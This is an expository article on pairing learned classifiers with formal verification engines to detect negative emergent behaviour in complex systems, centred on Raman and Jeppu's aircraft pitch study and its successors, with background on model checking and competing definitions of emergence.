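# Learned Classifiers That Flag Negative Emergent Behaviour for Formal Verification Engines

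## Complex systems, their measures, classifiers and formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers describe the system as a mathematical model, and an expert usually writes the requirement by hand as a precise property. A program called the verification engine then searches the model for a violation of the property or proves that there is none. In *An Approach for Formal Verification of Machine Learning based Complex Systems*, Raman and Jeppu (2019) proposed replacing the handwritten property with a trained classifier for systems whose worst behaviour nobody foresaw.

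Such systems are complex because even someone who knows every part finds it hard to predict what the whole will do. NASA's glossary of engineering terms defines emergent behaviour as unanticipated behaviour that a system shows because large numbers of its simple components interact. Emergent behaviour appears at the level of the whole system, and it is called negative when it is harmful.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a self-driving vehicle. A planner draws the path. A steering controller limits how fast the wheels may turn at low speed, to protect the steering gear. A safety system brakes hard when the vehicle strays from its path and comes too close to an obstacle. Each component is straightforward to build in isolation. In the example, the vehicle has to make a tight turn into traffic, with a concrete barrier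 ahead. It sets off slowly, so it cannot steer sharply enough and drifts towards the barrier. The safety system then brakes, which lowers the speed and tightens the steering limit further. The vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. A later analysis found no inherent flaw in the software design; the cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths.

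An engine might have found this fault if someone had first stated a property such as "the vehicle always eventually completes the turn". Verification establishes correctness only relative to stated properties, and it is difficult to determine whether a specification covers everything the system should satisfy (*Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization*, 2017). This is most difficult for emergent behaviour, because people do not write down what they have not anticipated. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael consider a full list of the correct and incorrect behaviours of autonomous systems intractable (*Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, 2024).

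Under the 2019 proposal, engineers collect runs of the system, label each as acceptable or harmful, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The verification engine then checks whether the model can produce any run that the classifier flags, including runs no one has observed.

### Measures of effectiveness and of performance

A run has to be measured before it can be labelled. A measure of effectiveness (MOE) indicates, at the boundary of the system, whether the system achieves its purpose. A measure of performance (MOP) describes a physical or functional attribute of one design or subsystem. Roedler and Jones (2005), in *Technical Measurement*, illustrate both with an imaginary satellite. The MOE is the customer's required service life of at least eight years. The satellite must make four corrections a year to hold its orbit, and leaving orbit at the end takes as much propulsion as three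 corrections. The MOP is therefore the propulsion system's capacity for 8 × 4 + 3 = 35 corrections. A satellite with a different design would face the same eight-year requirement but might need a different number of corrections.

A system can do well on an MOP and still fail its MOE. In the satellite example, service life also depends on the battery and the solar cells, so a satellite with propellant for 35 corrections meets its propulsion target but falls short on service life if its battery dies in the fifth year. Harm from interactions between subsystems can likewise appear only in the MOE, while every subsystem stays within its limits. This is a good reason to give the classifier both kinds of measure, as the 2019 design does.

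A formal verification engine needs a property with an exact meaning, but according to NASA's glossary, an MOE is typically qualitative or else unsuitable for direct use as a design requirement. In Raman and Jeppu's case study of aircraft pitch control, the MOE concerned flight comfort, and people can probably recognise an uncomfortable flight more easily than they can write a formula for one.

### Binary classifiers

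A binary classifier assigns each input to one of two classes. A learning algorithm trains it on examples, which are inputs already labelled with their class, and adjusts the model until its outputs match most of the labels. Litton and colleagues, for example, train classifiers to predict collisions of a simulated self-driving car. They record the relative position, velocity and acceleration of the vehicles every half second, from three seconds to one second before a potential collision. With 33 readings at each of five instants, each example consists of 165 numbers and a label, which is 1 if a collision followed and 0 if none did.

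Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for a new input, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Raman and Jeppu's classifier gives positive behaviour scores near 1 and negative behaviour scores near 0, the reverse of Litton and colleagues' numbering. In the 2019 study, the property required a score above 0.3 after a set time for the aircraft to settle, so a score of 0.3 or less at that point was a flag.

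The classifier can fail to flag a harmful behaviour (a miss) or flag an acceptable one (a false alarm). Statisticians call these errors false negatives and false positives, which can be confusing in a field where "negative" already means harmful.

The classifier flags every run that scores at or below a threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of harmful runs it misses but increase the number of acceptable runs it flags, and lowering it can do the reverse. Suppose ten test runs include four harmful ones, scoring 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and six acceptable ones, scoring 0.35, 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

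| Threshold | Misses (of 4 harmful runs) | False alarms (of 6 acceptable runs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 80% |

No threshold classifies all ten runs correctly, because one acceptable run scores lower than one harmful run. Accuracy, the share of runs classified correctly, is highest at a threshold of 0.30. An engineer who worries more about misses than false alarms would still choose 0.50.

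Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of a classifier when harm is rare. Litton and colleagues note that critical failures are often very rare in relatively mature autonomous vehicles. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every harmful run.

### Model checking

Model checking is verification by exhaustive search. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the example of a crossing with one light for the main road and one for the side road, each either red or green. The model consists of the possible states (four combinations of colours), the starting state (both red) and the permitted steps (at each step one light changes colour). The property to check is that the lights are never both green. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this property is □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), which means that at every moment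 the main road's light or the side road's light is not green.

The engine starts from two reds and follows every permitted step. The main road's light turns green, then the side road's does, and the property fails. These two steps are a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. Each light behaves correctly on its own, and the fault exists only in their combination, much as with the vehicle stuck in its turn.

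With a controller added, the lights take turns. The main road's light goes green and back to red, then the side road's light does the same, and the cycle repeats. This time the engine returns to its starting state after four steps without reaching a state in which both lights are green. It has visited every reachable state, meaning every state that can occur in some run from the permitted start, so the search proves that the two lights are never green together.

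In general, the engine compares the behaviours that the model can produce with those that violate the property. Any behaviour in both sets is a counterexample. The property holds if there are no counterexamples. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write this condition as Trace(TS) ∩ Words(¬φ) = ∅, where TS is the model and φ is the property. Using a learned property doesn't change the model's behaviours, but the classifier's decision boundary now determines which behaviours count as violations.

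Counterexamples also help engineers repair systems. The California Institute of Technology built a self-driving vehicle, Alice, for a US defence agency's competition. Its driving program received emergency-stop commands from the organisers. Engineers modelled the program in the Spin model checker and specified seven properties. Spin found that an early version did not always change state after a stop command. The program sampled the current command only at the start of each cycle, so if a "run" closely followed a "pause", the vehicle could keep driving. The team changed the program to queue the commands and process them one by one.

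Exhaustive search gets harder as a system grows because each added part multiplies the number of states. Ten lights that switch independently between two colours have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The proof also applies to a real crossing only if the crossing behaves as the model assumes, so it does not cover one where a lamp sticks on green.

### Bounded model checking and runtime verification

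Bounded model checking limits the search to a fixed number of steps, k. As Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, explain, the engine turns the question "is there a counterexample of length k?" into one large formula of true-or-false variables. The formula joins the starting condition, k copies of the rule for a permitted step, and the violation:

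I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ violation

A SAT solver then searches for truth values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe the counterexample state by state.

At the crossing without a controller, a search with k = 1 finds no fault, because only one light can turn green in a single step. A search with k = 2 finds the state in which both lights are green. Searching only one step is therefore not enough to show that the crossing is safe. In its basic form, the method can find faults but cannot prove that there are none.

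A bounded search can become a proof if the bound is large enough. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines a completeness threshold as a number k such that a property that holds on all runs up to length k holds on all runs of any length. For a simple safety property, one that excludes some bad state, *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) gives this threshold as the smallest number of steps needed to reach all states. The threshold is three for the crossing with its turn-taking controller. For other systems it can be too large for the search to reach in practice. Biere and colleagues mention a simple binary counter, which needs an exponential number of steps for the search to cover all its behaviour.

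Runtime verification checks a single execution as it runs, rather than searching through possible executions. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) describes how engineers state the property precisely, build a monitor that collects and assesses a record of the execution (the trace), and add the sensors or code the monitor needs while disturbing the system as little as possible. In the paper's worked example, the monitor reports the property as satisfied, violated or, while there is too little data to judge, unverified.

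At the crossing, the monitor could be a device that measures the current in both green lamps and raises an alarm as soon as both are on. It would detect the stuck lamp that the model left out. But it checks only the run that takes place, so it cannot show that future runs will be safe, and both lights are already green when the alarm sounds.

The same trained classifier may be used to assess one run of a system or to support a claim about all its runs. Litton and colleagues intend theirs for testing and for monitoring during operation, while Raman and Jeppu give theirs to a verification engine as the property to check.

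### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and complete if it proves every property that does hold. An engine can be sound but useless if it always returns "cannot tell", or complete but dangerous if it always returns "holds".

Full model checking of the crossing is sound and complete. Bounded model checking is sound as long as the user reports the bound with the result, but it is incomplete until the bound reaches the completeness threshold. Simplifying the model can make the check unsound or incomplete. If an engineer leaves out the controller to save computing time, the engine reports two greens, a counterexample that the real crossing cannot produce. The check is then incomplete, because the property holds but the engine fails to prove it. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* describes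 one remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which tests each counterexample against the detailed model to see whether it is spurious. If the engineer instead forgets a night-time mode in which the lights switch freely, the engine proves the property for a crossing that can in fact show two greens. That verdict is unsound for the real crossing, and no counterexample reveals the mistake.

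A formal proof covers every behaviour that the system model can reach, however rare, and a single exception would invalidate it. A classifier offers no such guarantee. Its accuracy is an average over a sample, so 99% accuracy on 10,000 test runs means 100 wrong answers. That figure is a fair estimate only for new runs generated in the same way as the sample.

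## The original design and its aircraft pitch study

Raman and Jeppu, two engineers at Honeywell, presented their design at the 2019 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). They tried it on a simulated aircraft with Simulink Design Verifier, a verification engine for block-diagram models built in the program Simulink. The classifier was new, but they already knew the engine and this kind of system. Jeppu's résumé (2022) lists a 2018 book chapter on checking flight control laws with the same engine.

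### The workflow

The design has seven steps:

1. Engineers analyse the behaviours that the system has already shown and build a model of its behaviour.
2. They label each behaviour as positive or negative.
3. They train the classifier on the labelled behaviours, described by the MOPs of the subsystems and the MOEs of the whole system.
4. They connect the trained classifier to the system model, so that it scores the behaviour while the model runs.
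5. They set up the verification engine and state the property, which is that no negative behaviour occurs within a specified period.
6. They run the engine, which searches for a run that the classifier flags.
7. When the system shows a new emergent behaviour, they label it, retrain the classifier and repeat the check.

After the fourth step the classifier can already serve as a monitor, because an engineer can watch its score during a simulation.

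The seventh step is necessary because the engine supplies new runs but no new labels. The aircraft might misbehave in a way that resembles nothing in the training data. The engine may well reach that behaviour during its search, but if the classifier scores it near 1, the engine treats it as acceptable. Somebody has to notice the harm by other means, such as a test flight or a pilot's complaint, before the classifier can learn to flag it.

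### The aircraft and its two controllers

The case study concerns pitch, the up-and-down angle of an aircraft's nose. A controller compares the desired pitch angle (the set point) with the actual one. It uses the difference, called the error, e, to compute a command, δ, that moves the nose towards the set point. The aircraft responds, the error changes, and the cycle repeats.

The conventional controller in the study is a PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that it adds together:

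δ = Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. A constant called a gain sets the strength of each response. The nose moves to the set point and stays there if the gains suit the aircraft, but otherwise it can overshoot, swing back and overshoot again. This oscillation depends on the controller and the aircraft together, so an engineer who studied either alone would not see it.

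The MOEs concerned flight comfort, which Raman and Jeppu divided into three grades. In a comfortable flight, the pitch is steady. Marginal discomfort feels like a gentle roller coaster that eventually stabilizes. Significant discomfort feels like a roller coaster that never stabilizes, although the swings do not grow without limit.

The aircraft pitch study simulated the PID controller in nine runs that varied the aircraft's speed, its mass and the air density by up to 20% in either direction. It treated the controller's stable response to a 5-degree set-point change as the standard of positive behaviour.

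They then replaced the PID controller with a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units whose strengths of connection a learning algorithm adjusts. The network received five inputs:

- the set point
- the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air)
- the pitch rate
- the pitch angle
- the error.

It learned to imitate the PID controller from about 3.7 million records of simulated runs. The slides list 75% of these records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which adds up to 105%. The training figure may be a mistake for 70%, which would bring the total to 100%.

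Raman and Jeppu deliberately stopped the training after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, because they wanted a system that would sometimes misbehave. The resulting controller was less stable than the PID controller, differed in response time, and was offset from the target angle.

The study therefore tested the method on a weakness that the engineers had planted. This weakness was more realistic than a fault written in by hand, since nobody chose the conditions under which the half-trained network would go wrong. But the engineers knew it was there and roughly what form it would take, so the study could not test whether the method reveals harm that nobody expects.

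### The zone-based classifier

Raman and Jeppu ran about 1,000 random test cases and plotted the aircraft's states to find out what normal behaviour looked like. When the aircraft is settling, a plot of its pitch angle against its pitch rate spirals in towards the set point, because each swing is smaller than the last. They defined the region these curves occupy as the "stable zone".

For contrast, they made the aircraft unstable by pushing speed, density and mass beyond the 20% limits. They expected the controller to fail because they had designed it for a limited range of conditions. Real flight control software avoids this problem by looking up different gains for different speeds and altitudes. The curves from the unstable runs looked clearly different from the inward spirals.

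The zone-based classifier uses an upper and a lower limit on the pitch angle for each pitch rate. The system counts as unstable when the angle is outside these limits, but the classifier is triggered only if the instability lasts for five frames (time steps of the simulation), which prevents it from reacting to momentary excursions.

Raman and Jeppu tested both controllers with this classifier in 20-second flight simulations that started inside the stable zone. The PID controller stayed well within the zone, but the neural controller left it in some scenarios. The neural controller oscillated without diverging, though they judged that this behaviour could affect comfort if the trend continued.

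The unstable runs used as examples of harm came from an aircraft outside its design limits, whereas the neural controller produced milder oscillations within a working loop. The study grades an oscillation that never settles as significant discomfort, even if it never diverges. A classifier that has learned to recognise an aircraft out of control may therefore miss oscillations that cause discomfort without loss of control.

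### The neural classifier

The second classifier was also a neural network. It took the same inputs as the neural controller, at the current instant and the previous five. If it received all five signals at all six instants, each record held 30 numbers. The data set had about 5 million records.

The earlier instants are useful because a single reading is ambiguous. An aircraft whose nose is 3 degrees too high may be returning smoothly to its set point or swinging past it in widening oscillations. The pitch rate shows which way the nose is moving, but what happens next also depends on mass, speed and air density, which are not among the inputs. A short series of readings shows how the aircraft is responding under those conditions.

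None of the five signals measures comfort directly. The workflow calls for a classifier that takes in both MOPs and MOEs, but in the pitch study the MOE could influence the classifier only through the labels. The classifier's output therefore reflects passenger comfort only if the people who labelled the runs drew the line between positive and negative where a passenger would. The classifier also has two classes while the comfort scale has three grades, so the labellers had to count marginal discomfort as either positive or negative.

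Raman and Jeppu assessed the network with a confusion matrix, a table that compares a classifier's verdicts with the true labels. It gives overall accuracy, as well as recall and precision for each class. For the negative class, recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the earlier example of ten test runs, a threshold of 0.30 gives three flags, all correct, and misses one harmful run, so precision is 100% and recall is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 gives six flags, two of them false alarms, so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 67%.

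Recall is the more important figure for verification, since a miss can hide a harmful run from the engine. But such figures can mislead when the examples are single records from a simulation. The study treats 200 frames as 2 seconds, so if each record is one frame, 5 million records amount to about 14 hours of flight, or 2,500 runs of 20 seconds. Neighbouring frames in a run are almost identical. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the test largely measures how well the network has memorised its training data. Setting aside whole runs for the test would give a better estimate of how the classifier performs on new runs that the engine constructs.

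### The property given to the engine

Raman and Jeppu first expressed stability in general terms. The system starts in a state s₀ inside a region Rₚ of positive behaviour. At time t₀ a disturbance of limited size, such as a gust of wind or a change of set point, pushes it away. The system then has a response time, Tᵣ, in which to return to equilibrium or to the region:

s(t₀ + Tᵣ) ∈ Rₚ

If it has not returned by then, the behaviour is negative. They suggested Tᵣ could be the system's "time to double", which in flight dynamics is the time an unstable motion takes to double in size. In the study it was 2 seconds, or 200 frames.

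The version for the neural classifier replaces the region with the classifier's score. A timer starts when the set point changes from 0 to 5. Once the timer has passed 200 frames, the score must be above 0.3. In the notation of temporal logic, with c for the score, this is

□(timer > 200 → c > 0.3)

Three invented runs show how the rule works.

| Run | Classifier's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
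| A | Drops to 0.1 at frame 60, then stays above 0.3 from frame 120 | Property holds |
| B | Stays at 0.1 from frame 50 onwards | Violation at frame 201 |
| C | Stays at 0.9 until frame 249, then drops to 0.2 | Violation at frame 250 |

The delay is meant to keep runs like A from being flagged as faults. Any aircraft is briefly unsettled after a sudden change of set point, so a rule without a delay could reject a good response. However, the rule checks nothing during the first 200 frames, so a search has to continue to at least frame 201 before the property can fail. A search that stopped at frame 220 would find the fault in B but not the one in C.

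The threshold is also lenient. A run that ends with a score of 0.4 satisfies the property, even though that score is closer to the negative end of the scale.

In the formal analysis, the engine could start from any state in the stable zone. Raman and Jeppu computed the set point from the initial error and held it constant, so the aircraft began some way from its target and had to settle. They required that the aircraft not diverge within 200 samples. The engine searches the zone for any starting state from which the aircraft fails to settle, whereas a simulation follows the aircraft from only one starting state.

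### What the engine and the classifiers found

The neural classifier gave the earlier warning. Its score approached zero at about frame 50, half a second into the run, while the zone-based classifier signalled at around frame 160. The rule that an excursion must persist for five frames explains very little of this 110-frame gap. The larger reason is probably that the zone-based classifier cannot signal until the aircraft has left the zone, whereas the neural classifier can respond to the pattern of movement beforehand.

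An extra 1.1 seconds of warning could be valuable for a monitor on board an aircraft, but only if the warnings are usually right. A classifier that flagged every large correction would also give early warnings. To judge whether the neural classifier does better than that, one would need to know how often it gives a low score at frame 50 to runs that later settle.

The early signal does not directly help the formal check, because the property does not constrain the score until after frame 200. Engineers could try to use the signal by setting an earlier deadline. With a deadline at frame 50, a bounded search would need only about a quarter as many steps, but engineers would first have to show that healthy runs already score above 0.3 by then.

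When Raman and Jeppu deliberately made the system unstable, the engine found a violation. This is evidence that the parts of the design work together, since the engine could analyse the model with the property attached and return a concrete run that broke it. It is weak evidence that the method finds hidden faults, because they already knew the system was unstable and an ordinary simulation would probably have shown it too. A harder test would be whether the engine could find a harmful run in a system that had passed many simulations.

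The engine did not prove that the system is stable. Raman and Jeppu report that such a proof takes significant computing resources and time, and they left the exhaustive analysis to future work. The study therefore demonstrates that the design can be used to search for faults, but it did not test whether the design can establish that a system is free of the negative behaviour the classifier can recognise.

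It is also unclear whether the aircraft needed a learned property, because the zone-based classifier detected the same kind of trouble, though later than the neural version. Its rule is a pair of limits on the pitch angle for each pitch rate, which an engineer can read, question and write down as an ordinary property. Raman and Jeppu argue that the neural version suits systems that contain machine learning because it can use the same inputs as the learned component. They add that the classifier works independently of the control algorithm or the process. The study only partly supports this, since it used two controllers but a single aircraft model.

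The better argument for learning is probably scale. People could draw the stable zone because two quantities, pitch angle and pitch rate, were enough to separate good runs from bad ones on a plot. With twenty interacting vehicles, such a plot may not exist, which would make a classifier that learns the boundary from examples much more attractive. The pitch study was too simple to show this advantage.

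In future work, Raman and Jeppu also planned to trace each counterexample to its root cause and correct the system, and to show that a system violates none of its applicable properties. They wanted to extend the design to systems of systems in which some members rely on machine learning and others on conventional control.

### Collision avoidance, systems of systems and a drone swarm

The same two engineers applied the approach to other systems over the next two years. Jeppu lists a six-page conference paper from 2020, "Formal Validation of Emergent Behavior in a Machine Learning Based Collision Avoidance System". Labels for collisions should be more reliable than labels for comfort, because people can agree much more easily on whether two vehicles have collided than on whether a flight was unpleasant.

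"Does The Complex SoS Have Negative Emergent Behavior? Looking For Violations Formally" (2021) moved to systems of systems (SoS), whose elements are themselves systems, each with its own purpose. An example is an electricity grid made up of separate local grids. The paper's title describes a search for violations, the half of the task that the engine had managed in the pitch study.

In the most developed successor to the 2019 study, *Framework for Formal Verification of Machine Learning Based Complex System-of-Systems*, Raman, Gupta and Jeppu (2023) studied a swarm of autonomous drones that change the shape of their formation to suit different missions. They first presented the work at INCOSE's 2021 symposium, where it won the best paper award. According to the abstract, conventional models govern some of the constituent systems and machine learning governs others, which is the extension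 that the 2019 study had proposed.

As before, a classifier learns from examples of positive and negative emergent behaviour and predicts which kind the swarm is exhibiting. A formal verification model is then used to assert negative behaviour. According to the abstract, the study quantifies the approach's effectiveness and performance, but the abstract includes no figures and no claim of a proof that the swarm is free of negative behaviour.

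A swarm fits the idea of emergence more closely than a single aircraft does. When two drones exchange places as the formation changes from a line to a wedge, each path may be safe by itself, and the only danger is that the drones meet where the paths cross. Measurements of one drone would not reveal this danger. A classifier would need measures of the whole formation, such as the smallest distance between any two drones. Finding that distance means checking 45 pairs in a swarm of 10 drones and 190 in a swarm of 20.

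The same growth makes verification harder. A proof already required too much computation for the single aircraft in the pitch study, and each added drone multiplies the number of states. Exhaustive verification is therefore likely to be hardest for the systems where a learned property would be most useful.

Raman and Jeppu co-wrote all four studies, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. Replication matters here because the researchers chose the system, the labels, the threshold and the deadline, and in the pitch study they also introduced the instability that the engine found. Another team could make its own choices on the same aircraft model to show how much the result depends on those choices.

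Some related work uses the classifier without a formal verification engine. *Framework for Complex SoS Emergent Behavior Evolution Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Raman and Murugesan, 2022) combines a classifier of emergent behaviour for a power grid with agents that learn from rewards. An undated IEEE Systems Council lecture abstract, *Understanding Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems & System-of-Systems*, presents the pitch controller and the drone swarm as examples of what classifiers can learn about emergent behaviour, but does not mention formal verification.

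## What counts as negative emergent behaviour

Someone has to decide which behaviours are harmful before engineers can train the classifier. Claiming that the method finds negative emergent behaviour also requires deciding which harmful behaviours are emergent, and researchers define "emergent" in several ways.

### Definitions in use

Raman and Jeppu define emergent behaviour broadly, as everything that arises from the interactions among a system's subsystems and components. This includes intended behaviour, such as an aircraft settling smoothly at its set point. They treat difficulty of prediction separately, as complexity, which depends on the system, the behaviour and the observer's capabilities. In the drone-swarm paper, which INCOSE (2026) reprinted in its magazine *INSIGHT*, the observer is the classifier, so training a better classifier for a swarm makes the swarm less complex in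 this sense.

An emergent behaviour is positive or negative depending on its effect on the measures of effectiveness (MOEs). The swarm paper adds that a member of a system of systems can meet all its MOEs while the whole system fails to meet its own. Labels therefore have to come from measurements of the whole system.

A different approach compares what a system does with what its developers specified. Ailane, Knieke and Rausch (2022), in *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?*, call a behaviour emergent if nobody specified it during development but it appears at run time. It may be beneficial, detrimental or neutral. They start from a model of software development in which the requirements, the design and the code each permit a set of behaviours, and each stage may only narrow the set it inherits:

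observed ⊆ implemented ⊆ designed ⊆ required

If every link holds, the finished system can do nothing outside its requirements, so emergent behaviour should be impossible, yet real systems show it. Ailane and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that the requirements are complete, and they add a set of unspecified behaviours to the model. Read literally, their definition excludes a counterexample that an engine finds before the system enters service, because nobody has yet seen the real system behave that way. The definition is therefore more useful for investigating incidents than for preventing them.

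*SAFER* (Batista de Melo, Ashrafiamiri et al., 2022) classifies behaviour by whether the designers predicted it and whether they wanted it. It defines emergent behaviour as anything "incorrect or anomalous", which excludes only behaviour that is both predicted and desired. Known bugs and harmless but unpredicted behaviour therefore both count as emergent.

The most mathematical definition concerns weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts but people need a computer to work out how. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, compare two sets of system states. L_whole contains the states that the system reaches when its parts interact. L_sum contains the combinations of states that the parts reach when each runs alone. The emergent states are those in the first set but not in the second:

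L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

Szabo and Teo applied this to a simulated flock of ducks and geese on an 8 × 8 grid. Each bird avoids collisions, matches the speed of nearby birds of its own kind and stays close to them. With ten birds, L_whole had 26 states, 23 of them emergent. L_sum had more than 13 million states, and the calculation took about an hour. For larger flocks, they replaced L_sum with a threshold on how far interaction had moved the system from its starting state. This allowed them to simulate 1,024 birds on a larger grid, where 4,060 of 4,072 states counted as emergent.

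A test that nearly every state passes doesn't help an engineer decide where to look. Szabo and Teo rely on an expert to narrow the search with a criterion such as "at least five birds of one kind fly together". They leave the question of whether the result is harmful to a later step.

Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, is interested only in harm. He defines emergent misbehaviour as failures that engineers did not predict from a system's components, interactions or design, and he suspects that "emergent" here mostly means "unexpected". He describes two ways in which a system can fail even though engineers have verified it. They may have verified properties P, Q and R but never thought of a property S that also matters. Or they may have overlooked an interaction. Components A and B together guarantee P, and A and C together guarantee Q, but C disturbs the other two in a way nobody considered,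 so P fails when all three run together:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

Pairing the classifier with the engine addresses both failures. The classifier substitutes for the missing property S, and the engine can find the overlooked interaction as long as the model includes all three components and the path by which C affects the others.

Rushby holds that a failure stops being emergent once someone can explain it. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, defines a phenomenon as emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts, so that the definition does not depend on what the observer knows. The concept of a traffic jam does not apply to a single car, so a jam is emergent however well engineers understand it.

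### A deadlock under each definition

Kopetz and colleagues give an example that these definitions classify differently. A seat-reservation program runs many processes at once. One lock protects the payment data and another protects the seat data, and only one process can hold each lock at a time. Type A processes take the payment lock and then the seat lock, while type B processes take them in the opposite order. Each type works correctly without the other. When both run, an A process may take the payment lock just as a B process takes the seat lock. Each then waits for the other's lock, and the system halts forever. Computer scientists call this a deadlock and have been able to explain it fully since about 1970.

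| Definition | Is the deadlock emergent? |
|---|---|
| Raman and Jeppu | Yes, because it arises from interaction. It is also negative, because customers cannot book seats. |
| Ailane and colleagues | Only if nobody specified it and it occurs in operation. |
| Batista de Melo and colleagues | Yes, because it is incorrect, even if the designers knew of it. |
| Szabo and Teo | It depends on what the model records as a state. |
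| Rushby | Yes for a team that failed to predict it, no for a team that did predict it. |
| Kopetz and colleagues | Yes, because no isolated process can halt in this way. |

Under Szabo and Teo's definition, whether the deadlock is emergent depends on what a state records. If a state records only the locks that each process holds, the deadlock is not emergent. Process A, running alone, at some point holds only the payment lock, and B, running alone, at some point holds only the seat lock, so L_sum already contains the deadlocked combination. If the state also records whether a process is stuck waiting, the deadlock is emergent, because neither process ever gets stuck when it runs alone.

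The classifier does not determine whether harm is emergent, because it learns to separate harmful runs from acceptable ones whatever the cause. If a broken sensor made the aircraft oscillate exactly as a badly tuned controller does, the classifier would flag both cases. To show that the harm is emergent, engineers would have to trace the counterexample and confirm that each part met its own specification.

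The most practical definition for pairing a classifier with a verification engine keeps Raman and Jeppu's test of harm, which is the behaviour's effect on the measures of effectiveness (MOEs). It also requires that the behaviour arise from the interaction of parts and be hard to predict from the parts alone. Under this definition, the deadlock counts as negative emergent behaviour for a team that examined each type of process separately, and a counterexample can count before anyone gets hurt.

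### The labelling problem

Even with an agreed definition, the training data pose a difficulty for a method that is meant to find harm nobody foresaw. The argument runs as follows:

1. A supervised classifier, meaning one that learns from labelled examples, needs examples of negative behaviour.
2. People can label a behaviour only after it has occurred, whether in service, in a test or in a simulation.
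3. The classifier therefore learns to recognise behaviour that resembles known trouble.
4. A new kind of harm may not resemble known trouble, so nothing guarantees that the classifier will flag it.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on thousands of formation changes by a drone swarm, and every negative example is a collision or a near miss. The classifier learns to treat small, shrinking distances between drones as signs of failure. In a new kind of failure, each drone gives way to its neighbour, and the swarm hovers in place until the batteries run down. The distances stay large and steady, as they do in the best runs, so the classifier may well give the run a high score.

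Simulation makes the second premise less restrictive than it sounds. Raman and Jeppu obtained negative examples without waiting for an accident by pushing a simulated aircraft beyond its design limits. A large set of random simulations might also reveal the hovering swarm before the first flight. But someone would have to notice it among thousands of runs, and there would be little need for the engine if simulation could show every harmful behaviour in advance.

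The conclusion is also only about guarantees. Classifiers often handle new examples correctly. If two drones collide in a formation that never appeared in the training data, the distance between them still shrinks first, and a classifier that has learned this sign can flag the run. A classifier can be expected to recognise known negative behaviours when they recur, as well as close variants of them. How much a variant can differ and still be recognised depends largely on what the classifier measures.

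### Labels from measured outcomes

One way to address the labelling problem is to label runs by measured outcome, so nobody has to recognise each kind of bad behaviour. If an MOE requires the swarm to reach its new formation within ten minutes, the hovering run gets a negative label whatever caused the delay.

This is a good way to produce labels, but engineers who can calculate the MOE from the model may not need a classifier. They can give the MOE directly to the engine as an ordinary property, such as "the swarm reaches its formation within ten minutes". A classifier is more useful when people can judge an outcome but cannot write a formula for it, as with comfort in the pitch study, or when the outcome comes too late to act on, as with the collisions that Litton and colleagues predict.

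A classifier that predicts an outcome relies on early signs, and a new mechanism may produce different ones. A ten-minute limit gives the hovering run the correct label once that run is in the data, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise hovering twenty seconds into a run if no training run contained it.

Outcome labels also cover only the outcomes somebody chose to measure. A swarm judged only on speed and collisions would get positive labels even for flights so noisy that people below could not sleep. This is the same problem as Rushby's missing property S, but here the property is missing from the training data as well as the specification.

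### Anomaly detection and SAFER

Anomaly detection does not rely on the first premise, because it learns only from examples of normal behaviour. It flags whatever differs from them, so it could flag the hovering swarm even if nobody had ever seen a swarm get stuck.

For safety-critical systems, Kopetz and colleagues recommend a related safeguard, an independent monitor that compares the system's actual state with its intended state and warns of any deviation. Since emergent harm takes time to develop, an early warning may leave time to act. They argue that such a monitor could have averted the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. This is plausible but untested, and the monitor would have had to distinguish a malfunctioning market from one reacting to bad news.

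SAFER, the framework that Batista de Melo and colleagues built at the University of California, Irvine, combines anomaly detection with handwritten properties. It checks a program only at run time.

Designers first describe the program as a set of periodic state machines. Each machine has a fixed period, a set of states, a starting state, rules for moving between states, and lists of the variables it shares with other machines. SAFER generates skeleton code from this description, and programmers complete it. The code records every change of state, and these records form the execution trace.

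Runtime verification then checks nine properties, which are the same for every program:

- A machine executes only one state at a time.
- An exported variable joins a message queue.
- An import waits until the queue holds the variable it needs.
- The time spent in a state does not exceed the period.
- The machine evaluates its transition conditions every period.
- States in different machines can execute simultaneously.
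- The statements in a state finish within the period.
- A machine moves only to a state that its rules permit.
- A machine's variables stay local to it.

These nine rules cover the orderly execution of a program but not its purpose, so a collision-avoidance program could satisfy all of them and still steer into a wall.

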